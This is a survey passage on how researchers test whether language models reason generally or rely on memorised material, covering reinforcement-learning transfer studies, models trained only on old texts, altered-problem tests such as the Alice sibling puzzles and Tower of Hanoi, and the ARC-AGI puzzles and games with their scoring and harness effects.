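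The model did worse at combining skills. Practice often raised its scores on the separate skills to over 69%, and one score rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But scores on the combined problems usually rose by only a few points, and by 15 at most. One problem was to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The model had practised finding common factors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, but this training did not improve its scores on problems like this one.

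Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy hardly improved, and was often 0% after training. The one notable gain, 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. In one case, training lowered accuracy on unusual problems about the rank of a matrix from 70% to 40%, while raising it by 56 points on ordinary matrix rank problems.

That loss makes the other results harder to interpret. The model evidently had a method for the unusual matrix problems and became less likely to use it after training on 1,000 problems that rewarded something else. Low scores after narrow training may therefore reflect a habit as well as a missing ability. Counting too many and subtracting is also a textbook trick, which had probably appeared in the model's earlier training. The results are good evidence that a small amount of reinforcement learning on one type of problem doesn't make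 a small model inventive, but weak evidence about larger models with broader training.

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, which are now old. The models' accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew more complex. On harder matrix problems that it got wrong, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, spent less of its reasoning on calculation, down from about 65% to under 40%, and more on guessing the answer. Its calculations were more accurate than on easy problems, so at least some of its failures came from giving up on a method it could use.

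### Practising logic without facts

The results are more encouraging when the training is about reasoning in general. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used symbolic puzzles that contain no facts about the world. For deduction, which draws conclusions from given rules, the model had to find true or false values that satisfy a formula. For induction, which infers a rule from examples, it had to find the next number in a sequence. For abduction, which looks for a plausible explanation, it had to work back from a goal to the facts that would make it true. Two larger models wrote out solutions, and two open models, each with eight billion weights, learned from them.

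The researchers then tested these models on questions in ordinary English, including detective puzzles, explanations of everyday events, and true and false claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The largest gain was 14.6 points, the best of 320 comparisons across five tests and 64 combinations of model, teacher, training method and puzzle type. The typical effect was smaller. Scores improved in 50 of the 64 combinations on everyday explanations and in 41 on a test of logic in plain English.

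Training on deduction helped most, even on tests that required another kind of reasoning. On the detective puzzles, which depend on abduction, one model scored 44.5% after training on deduction and 38.6% after training on abduction. Part of the benefit may come from learning to reason from the information in the question. In one logic problem, the model before training used real geography instead of the stated premise about Antarctica's location, and got the answer wrong. After training on deduction, it used the premise and answered correctly.

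These gains are the kind of transfer we would expect if models acquire general skills. The puzzles can't have taught the models anything about detectives or Twitter, so the models must have learned about those in earlier training. It is less clear whether the logic was new to them. Cao and colleagues used only one kind of puzzle for each type of reasoning, so the ranking of the three types could also reflect the choice of puzzles.

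### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Ordinary test scores make it hard to distinguish between the two. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. With 256 independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60%, the model will seem to have learned something new, although it could already solve the problem occasionally. Researchers therefore often compare models over many attempts.

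In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the original models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models solved more when each had many. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *ProRL*. They trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and their model then solved some problems that the original failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

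The shortest-path experiment is the best-controlled evidence for the sceptics. Tong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning never beat the best model trained on correct solutions, either on new maps or on longer routes. Reinforcement learning did prevent the decline that came from training too long on the same solutions. But even with the shortest route from ten attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning did only about as well as the other model did in one attempt. Reinforcement learning seems to have narrowed the range of routes the model produced.

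However, Tong and colleagues point out that their task leaves little room for reinforcement learning to help. Reinforcement learning should help most when a correct answer is hard to produce but easy to check, and a computer can find a shortest route almost as easily as it can check one. Their comparison also requires correct solutions for a model to copy. For a problem nobody has solved, there are none, so no model could be trained on them to outperform one that learns by trial and error.

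Sun and colleagues' results support each side. Training produced a large gain on harder logic puzzles but no progress on the hardest common-factor problems. Both results make sense because the method can strengthen only what a model occasionally gets right. If a model succeeds 3% of the time and makes eight attempts at each problem, about one problem in five produces a success to learn from. At a success rate of 0.01%, fewer than one problem in 1,000 does. But success on moderately hard problems can raise the odds on harder ones, so a long and well-chosen training sequence could enable a model to solve much harder problems than it could at first.

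This makes the dispute partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof that nobody has written. The ability to write that proof shouldn't count as old just because the model might have produced it in a trillion attempts before training. It is more useful to compare how much computation the model needs before and after training, and on that measure reinforcement learning can plainly add a lot. The evidence that it adds new methods is weaker, but much of the evidence against comes from small models and short training runs.

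### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Another way to control what a model knows is to train it only on old texts. Everything discovered later is then new to it, and it can still learn from a large amount of real language. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget later discoveries doesn't work reliably, because that knowledge can still affect its answers indirectly.

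One of the largest of these historical models is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In April 2026, *Introducing talkie* described a test of whether models trained on such text can learn to program. The models had up to 100 attempts at each of a standard set of short tasks in Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples. In one task, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It succeeded by writing nearly the same line with a minus sign in place of a plus.

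This result is valuable despite its simplicity, because the model learned in context something that it can't have memorised. It adapted an example in its prompt and didn't have to devise a method, but it still had to recognise that decoding reverses encoding and express this in a notation from six decades after the latest book in its training data.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. In the talkie report's version, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the test is whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. The report presented this as a question for future research.

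A smaller experiment tried something similar with earlier physics, using GPT-1900, a model trained on 22 billion tokens, mostly from before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about experiments that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics test, and a later version scored higher.

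That is far from a rediscovery of quantum physics. Someone who knew the later physics chose the experiments, and the training rewarded the model for identifying why the old theory failed. The date limit was also loose. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes further training on physics texts up to 1905. Max Planck had proposed in 1900 that hot objects emit energy in fixed amounts, so the training data may have included part of the answer. The developer has since begun a version with a strict 1900 limit.

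Leaks of this kind are a problem for every historical model, since a modern preface or a wrongly dated scan can reveal later events. The makers of talkie avoided using modern AI to read scanned pages because it can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced a more systematic check, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can name events after its cutoff, later text has leaked into its training data. A model without leaks should also get worse at predicting descriptions of events around its cutoff, as the historical models in the study did. But a modern language model chose the events, so the check favours well-known ones and could miss a leaked physics paper.

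If a model trained only on text from before 1911 derived general relativity, the result would be hard to explain as recall. A failure would be much less informative. Surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what current models are trained on, so the model would be weaker than they are in every subject. Nearly all physicists alive in 1911 also failed to derive the theory.

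## Tests with altered and freshly generated problems

Most researchers cannot control what a commercial model is trained on, but they can change the test questions. They can alter details of a familiar problem that should not matter, such as the names or numbers, while keeping its structure and difficulty the same. A model that uses a general method should do about equally well on every version, while one that relies on memory or surface features should do worse on the altered ones. Researchers can also generate new problems for each test, so the exact questions are unlikely to have been in the training data.

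Altering a problem can easily make it harder by accident. For example, changing 3 + 4 to 3,847 + 4,968 keeps the structure but adds three carries. Many disputes about these tests are about whether the altered version was harder for an ordinary reason like this.

### Unfamiliar rules and irrelevant remarks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a convention in each of several familiar tasks but kept the procedure the same. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. In 14 + 58, 4 + 8 makes one nine and three, so the solver writes 3, carries 1 and gets 73 instead of the usual 72. Other tasks used chess with the knights and bishops swapped, or a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually beat chance on the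 altered tasks but did much worse than on the standard ones. The models seemed to have partly general procedures that worked best under the usual conventions.

Reasoning models later narrowed this kind of gap but did not close it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* o1 improved most on rare variants of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

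A similar dispute arose over analogies between strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 did at least as well as university students on most such problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then tried alphabets in an unusual order, which they printed in the prompt. If b and u trade places, for example, the letter after t is b, so q r s t should change to q r s b. People still did well, but the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

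Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at for other reasons. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule. However, the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study had managed without a computer, so GPT-4 was less flexible than they were.

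*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on altered school mathematics problems. The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned 100 word problems from a well-known test into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Changing the names had little effect on scores and changing the numbers had more, but GPT-4o's score fell by less than one percentage point. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. On problems with such remarks, GPT-4o's score fell by about 32 points and that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by about 17.5.

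### The Alice in Wonderland problems

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, pointed out that GPT-4o handled the altered numbers in GSM-Symbolic well. Their own problem is simpler, but scores varied much more between its versions. Alice has a given number of brothers and sisters, and the task is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because her brother's sisters include Alice herself. If she has four sisters and one brother, the answer is 5.

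The researchers used four versions:

| Alice's siblings | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

Each model received each version at least 30 times with each of three prompts. One prompt simply asked for a solution, one told the model to think carefully and check its work, and one allowed only the final answer.

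Language models without special training in long reasoning did badly. Averaged over the versions of the problem and the prompts that let the models show their working, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most others stayed below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer. Accuracy also varied widely between versions. In 60 attempts at each, GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother.

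To find the cause, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the family and changed the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that scored near zero on the original did well on all three. The researchers concluded that the models had the basic skills and failed to recognise the same structure in different versions. This goes slightly too far, because none of these questions requires seeing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, which may be the step that the models missed. But a missing skill wouldn't explain why GPT-4 took that step with one set of numbers and not with another. (The order in which the problem mentions brothers and sisters also varies, but that shouldn't matter to a general solver.)

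Nezhurina and colleagues published the original problem in mid-2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released soon afterwards, solved it almost every time but did badly on a similar problem that they had not yet published. In that problem, Alice and Bob are siblings, and the solver must work out how many brothers Alice has from the number of sisters she has and the number of brothers Bob has. The researchers suspected that the original problem had been in Claude's training data. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to nearly perfect on most versions of the original, but it still did poorly on the similar problem. Exposure to the original during training could therefore explain Claude's results, though there was little time for the problem to enter its training data.

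Reasoning models did much better, but most were still inconsistent. For these tests, the researchers avoided the versions most likely to have leaked. One replacement used friends instead of siblings, with everyone a friend of everyone else. Success in competition mathematics was a poor predictor of success on this version.

| Reasoning model | MATH-500 (competition problems) | AIME 2024 (harder competition) | Friends problem |
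|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The first row gives some support to the idea of general skills. s1.1-32B beat much larger models on the Alice problems, although its developers had made it by training an ordinary model on a small set of written-out solutions to unrelated problems.

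The models' results differed more on harder versions. In one, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has six nephews and nieces, three of whom are Alice and her siblings, which leaves three cousins. Her father's brother has five nephews and nieces and two sons, which gives 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 more, for a total of seven cousins. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right less than 20% of the time on such problems, while o1-preview was right almost every time. On another problem, about overlapping circles of colleagues, even o1-preview's accuracy ranged from under 60% to over 80% depending on a single number.

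These results are strong evidence that a high mathematics score does not prove reliable reasoning. They are weaker evidence about current models. The newest of the main models in the study, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, and its scores on the friends, cousins and colleagues problems already averaged above 70% and varied little between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out contamination for models with secret training data, and they acknowledged that their problems lack variety.

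### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, changed the size of a problem instead of its details. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, while models had scored lower, which suggested that the older questions had leaked into training data. The paper therefore used four puzzles that a program can generate at any size and check move by move.

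The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying people across a river without leaving certain people together.

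Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, taking 25 samples at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not prevent the failures. The researchers took these results as a sign of a basic limit on how these models reason.

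In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test. Apple's larger river puzzles used a boat that holds three people, and those with six or more pairs have no solution under the rules. The models scored zero for not solving them.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi tests measured how much text a model could write out. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disc solution takes around 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution takes around 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Some models also stopped early, writing that they wanted to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

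The first objection is correct, so the largest river puzzles don't count as evidence. The second is weaker because most models failed before nine discs, as Lawsen acknowledged, and nine discs need only 511 moves, or about 5,100 tokens. The program is also a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so writing it may be recall. A person can know the method and still make a mistake over 511 moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a solver would finish without an error in about 0.6% of attempts.

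A second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reported that models easily solved very large river puzzles once the researchers used only solvable ones. But models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give the moves in small batches. Apple's result therefore still shows only that the models of early 2025 failed to carry out a long procedure accurately in one go.

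That limit depends more on how people use a model than on what it can work out. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the 20-disc puzzle into single moves, gave the model the strategy and had several copies vote on each move. The copies together made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, this is evidence about how reliably a model can carry out a method, not about whether it can discover one.

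### Sequences from a theory of complexity

Sibling problems and river crossings come from human culture, so similar ones are bound to appear in training data. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by generating sequences of 0s and 1s and ranking them by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. No method can compute this length exactly for every sequence. Their group, led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, estimates it for short sequences by running a huge number of tiny programs and recording their outputs. For longer sequences, it adds up the estimates for short blocks and adjusts for blocks that repeat.

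In the main test, a model has to give a formula that reproduces each of 100 binary sequences. For 010101010101, it could just print the sequence, list the positions of the 1s, or write "repeat 01 six times". Only the last has found the pattern, so the score favours answers of that type:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences with a correct formula that neither copies nor lists, ρ₂ is the share with a correct list of positions, and ρ₃ is the share with a correct copy. Each δ ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the formulas become simpler relative to the sequences. ChatGPT-4.5 listed the positions correctly for every sequence, with a δ₂ of 0.419, so it scored 0.042, the best result of any language model.

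| Score | Models, as the researchers label them |
|---|---|
| 0.042 | ChatGPT-4.5 |
| 0.033 to 0.034 | o1-Mini, Claude-3.7, Claude-3.5 |
| 0.012 | o1-Preview |
| 0.007 to 0.008 | Gemini, Cursor-Small, ChatGPT-4o-Mini, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek |
| 0.001 to 0.004 | Llama-4-Scout, Grok-3 |
| 0.000 | ChatGPT-5.2, ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5, Claude-Opus-4, Claude-Sonnet-4, Grok-4.1, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen-3, Mistral-Large-3, Mistral-Large-2405, Meta |

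The newest models, from late 2025, got nothing right. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil agreed that developers are tuning models to tests based on human abilities and neglecting deeper ones. But he thought language models could do some very basic abstract reasoning, and their progress had surprised him.

The zeros are hard to accept as a measure of ability. Copying a sequence into a print command counts as correct, and ChatGPT-4o-Mini did this every time. It is much more likely that the newer models tried something more ambitious and got it wrong, or that the prompt or the marking didn't suit them, than that they can't copy a short string. The scoring also produces strange results. Claude-3.7 was right on 81% of sequences and Claude-3.5 on 20%, but they got the same score because 6% of Claude-3.5's answers were of the most valuable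 type.

The group's own method, which also defines what counts as simple, received the perfect score of 1.000. For short sequences, what counts as simple depends heavily on the choice of programming language, and a patternless sequence has no description much shorter than the sequence itself. The ranking also excludes sequences of ordinary whole numbers, on which models did much better. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed those better results to memory, and they may be right. Generating fresh problems from a mathematical theory is still a good way to limit contamination, but the test would be more informative if it included a human comparison and gave credit for every correct rule.

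### Methods from the study of animals and babies

Melanie Mitchell, who was also involved in the letter-string dispute, thinks AI researchers should adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, which cannot explain their own thinking. In her August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, she described AI as a kind of "alien intelligence". Researchers who study babies and animals have long experience with subjects that give the right response for the wrong reason.

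In an example from infant research, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a puppet show in which one character helped a climber up a hill and another pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, which suggested that babies judge behaviour before they can talk. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber also bounced happily at the top of the hill. When they moved the bouncing to the scene with the pusher, babies preferred the pusher. A later replication with about 1,000 babies in many laboratories found no preference for the helper.

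Researchers can do the same with a language model by taking the most mundane explanation for a success and designing a version of the problem that the model would fail if that explanation were true. Failures need similar checks, because a baby that doesn't reach for a toy may be tired, and a model that stops at 200 moves may stop because the answer is long. The questions about Alice's total siblings and the solvable river puzzles are controls of this kind. Apple's original test would have been much more convincing if it had included such controls.

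### What a fall in score proves

People also do worse when a problem changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the children calculated an age from the two numbers, much as models subtracted Oliver's small kiwis. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) gave adults a three-disc Tower of Hanoi disguised as stories about monsters passing globes to each other. The hardest version took them about 16 times as long as the easiest, although the underlying problem was identical.

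Nobody would conclude that those adults couldn't reason. A fall in score doesn't prove this about a model either, but it does prove that the original score overstated how reliably the model could apply its method. To conclude that a model is less flexible than people, researchers must give people the same altered problems. Lewis and Mitchell did this, and people's scores fell less than the models' scores. Nezhurina and colleagues reasonably describe the sibling problem as easy for adults, but they compare only models' scores. Trying a plain hint, as in the tumour experiments, also helps.

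A steady score is not conclusive either. Llama 3.1 8B became steady on the original sibling problem after training on it, but then failed on the version with Alice and Bob. Developers can train on any published set of alterations, so the best evidence comes from changes they haven't seen. Even success on those would mainly show that a model can apply familiar methods reliably, because an altered problem seldom needs a new method.

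## Unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC tests

The ARC tests use new problems instead of altered ones. Each problem has its own rule, and the problems used for scoring are secret. François Chollet, who argued in 2024 that language models only appear to reason, created the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and an annual competition.

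For several years the tests were among the best evidence for Chollet's view, because language models failed at puzzles that ordinary people could solve in half a minute. In November 2026, a model scored 100% on the newest version, which had come out less than eight months earlier.

### Grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, some unknown rule has turned the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Here is a simple invented puzzle on 5-by-5 grids with a black background:

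- The first grid has a vertical line of three blue cells on the left and a single red cell on the right. In its partner, only the blue line remains.
- The second has a horizontal pair of blue cells on the left and a two-by-two red square on the right. Only the red square remains.
- The third has a vertical line of three green cells and a two-by-two yellow square. Only the yellow square remains.

After the first pair, the rule could be to keep the blue shape, the shape on the left, the tallest shape or the one with the most cells. The second pair rules out keeping the blue shape or the one on the left. The third rules out keeping the tallest, because the green line is taller than the yellow square. That leaves the shape with the most cells, so if the new grid has a T made of five grey cells and a line of four pink ones, the solver should erase the pink line. Stranger rules always fit the examples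 too, but people rarely think of them.

The puzzles are supposed to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that an object is a single thing that persists. Vocabulary and school subjects shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. In a harder version of the example, the remaining shape might slide until it hits a wall and then take the wall's colour. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version, people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second. More than 400 untrained people helped test ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved each puzzle.

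ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice and scores systems on others. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which carries a small risk of leaks because the puzzles pass through the developers' servers. It guards a fully private set more tightly and uses it for the competition.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

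The player therefore has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. One of the public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

Like the puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, which also includes the ideas that things fall and bounce and that some objects pursue goals. The designers banned numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games distinct, they looked for a single program that could solve two games. If that program was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. They also ran random play for a million steps to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

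Only 25 of the games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the puzzles.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, though the launch paper, as revised in April, gives the number as 486. Each person played a series of games for 90 minutes, with one attempt at each, and received about $130 plus $5 for every game they completed. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who played it completed it, and for most games five or more did.

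ARC Prize says humans solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is easy to misread. In its own figures for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The hidden games are harder. A typical person would probably fail more than half of the games, so a score of 100% is far above average human performance.

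### How the scoring works

Finishing a game isn't enough for a full score, because ARC Prize also counts how many actions the player took. For each level l, let h be the number of actions that a typical successful person needed and a the number that the AI system took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the game score is

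E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

The first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on others. The overall score is the average over all games. Suppose a system plays an invented game with five levels and gets stuck on the last.

| Level | Person's actions | System's actions | Level score | Level score × weight |
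|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.59. Dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a game score of 37%. This is below the limit for completing four levels, which is 10/15, or 67%, so the limit doesn't change the score. The system finished four of the five levels but lost a lot of credit for wasted moves, especially on the third, where it took twice as many actions as a person and got a quarter of the points. ARC Prize also stops a system that uses more than five times as many actions on a level as a person typically does.

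At first, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best person. ARC Prize switched to the median number of actions among people who completed the level, because a lucky early choice could make the old standard nearly impossible to match. This change, along with a slightly higher cap on level scores, raised results by only about half a percentage point.

Under this formula, a model can write thousands of words before each move without losing points. The people in the study were paid for finishing games and had little reason to limit their moves. Comparing numbers of moves shows how much experience of a game each player needed, but probably makes people look less efficient than they could be.

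### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In a five-level game, completing only the first level as efficiently as a person earns 1/15 of the game's score, or 6.7%. A model could therefore average 0.50% by doing this in about four of the 55 semi-private games and scoring zero in the rest.

The table below combines results from the launch paper, ARC Prize's *Results* and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's common set-up for comparing models. The Standard harness figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026) reported those for the last three models in *ARC Prize 2026*.

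| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | — | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% | 30.16% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.46% |
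| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100.00% |

A model could be good at the grid puzzles and still be bad at the games. GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the puzzles in July but could barely play the games. In November, a smaller model called Inkling 2 Small still scored only 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, though it scored 81.7% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Both tests ask the solver to infer unknown rules, so if the puzzle scores had measured a general ability to do this, these models should have done better on the games. But the games also require other skills, such as exploring and keeping track of a long history.

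GPT-6 Astra had both. In its higher-scoring set-up, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the leading models worked out how a game behaved, they generally played it about as efficiently as people did. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the colours of two mechanisms. When another research team's harness let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for the game with the guards, added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.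 This is much closer to working out a game's rules than to recalling an answer.

### What a harness changes

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came out on the same day and are for the same semi-private games. The scores differ mostly because of memory.

In the Standard harness, the model sees the current frame and chooses an action. The harness keeps the model's visible reply for the next turn, so the model can write notes for later turns, but it discards the model's private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness also drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit, which is fewer than the number of moves a person needs for some levels.

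The Provider Adapter harness lets each developer use its own memory features. For OpenAI's models, these are retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning gives the model access to its private reasoning from earlier turns. With compaction, the software summarises a conversation that has become too long, and the model continues from the summary instead of losing the beginning.

In July, OpenAI reported that turning on both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. These figures are for the easier public games, so they aren't directly comparable with the semi-private scores in the table. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. It argued that the old set-up forced the model to work out the game again on every move, although OpenAI trains and sells its models with their earlier reasoning available.

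ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The settings in the first column control how much the model reasons before it answers, and the costs cover the whole run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
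| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With its memory intact, the model scored almost perfectly at every effort setting. Without it, the score depended heavily on effort, and the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

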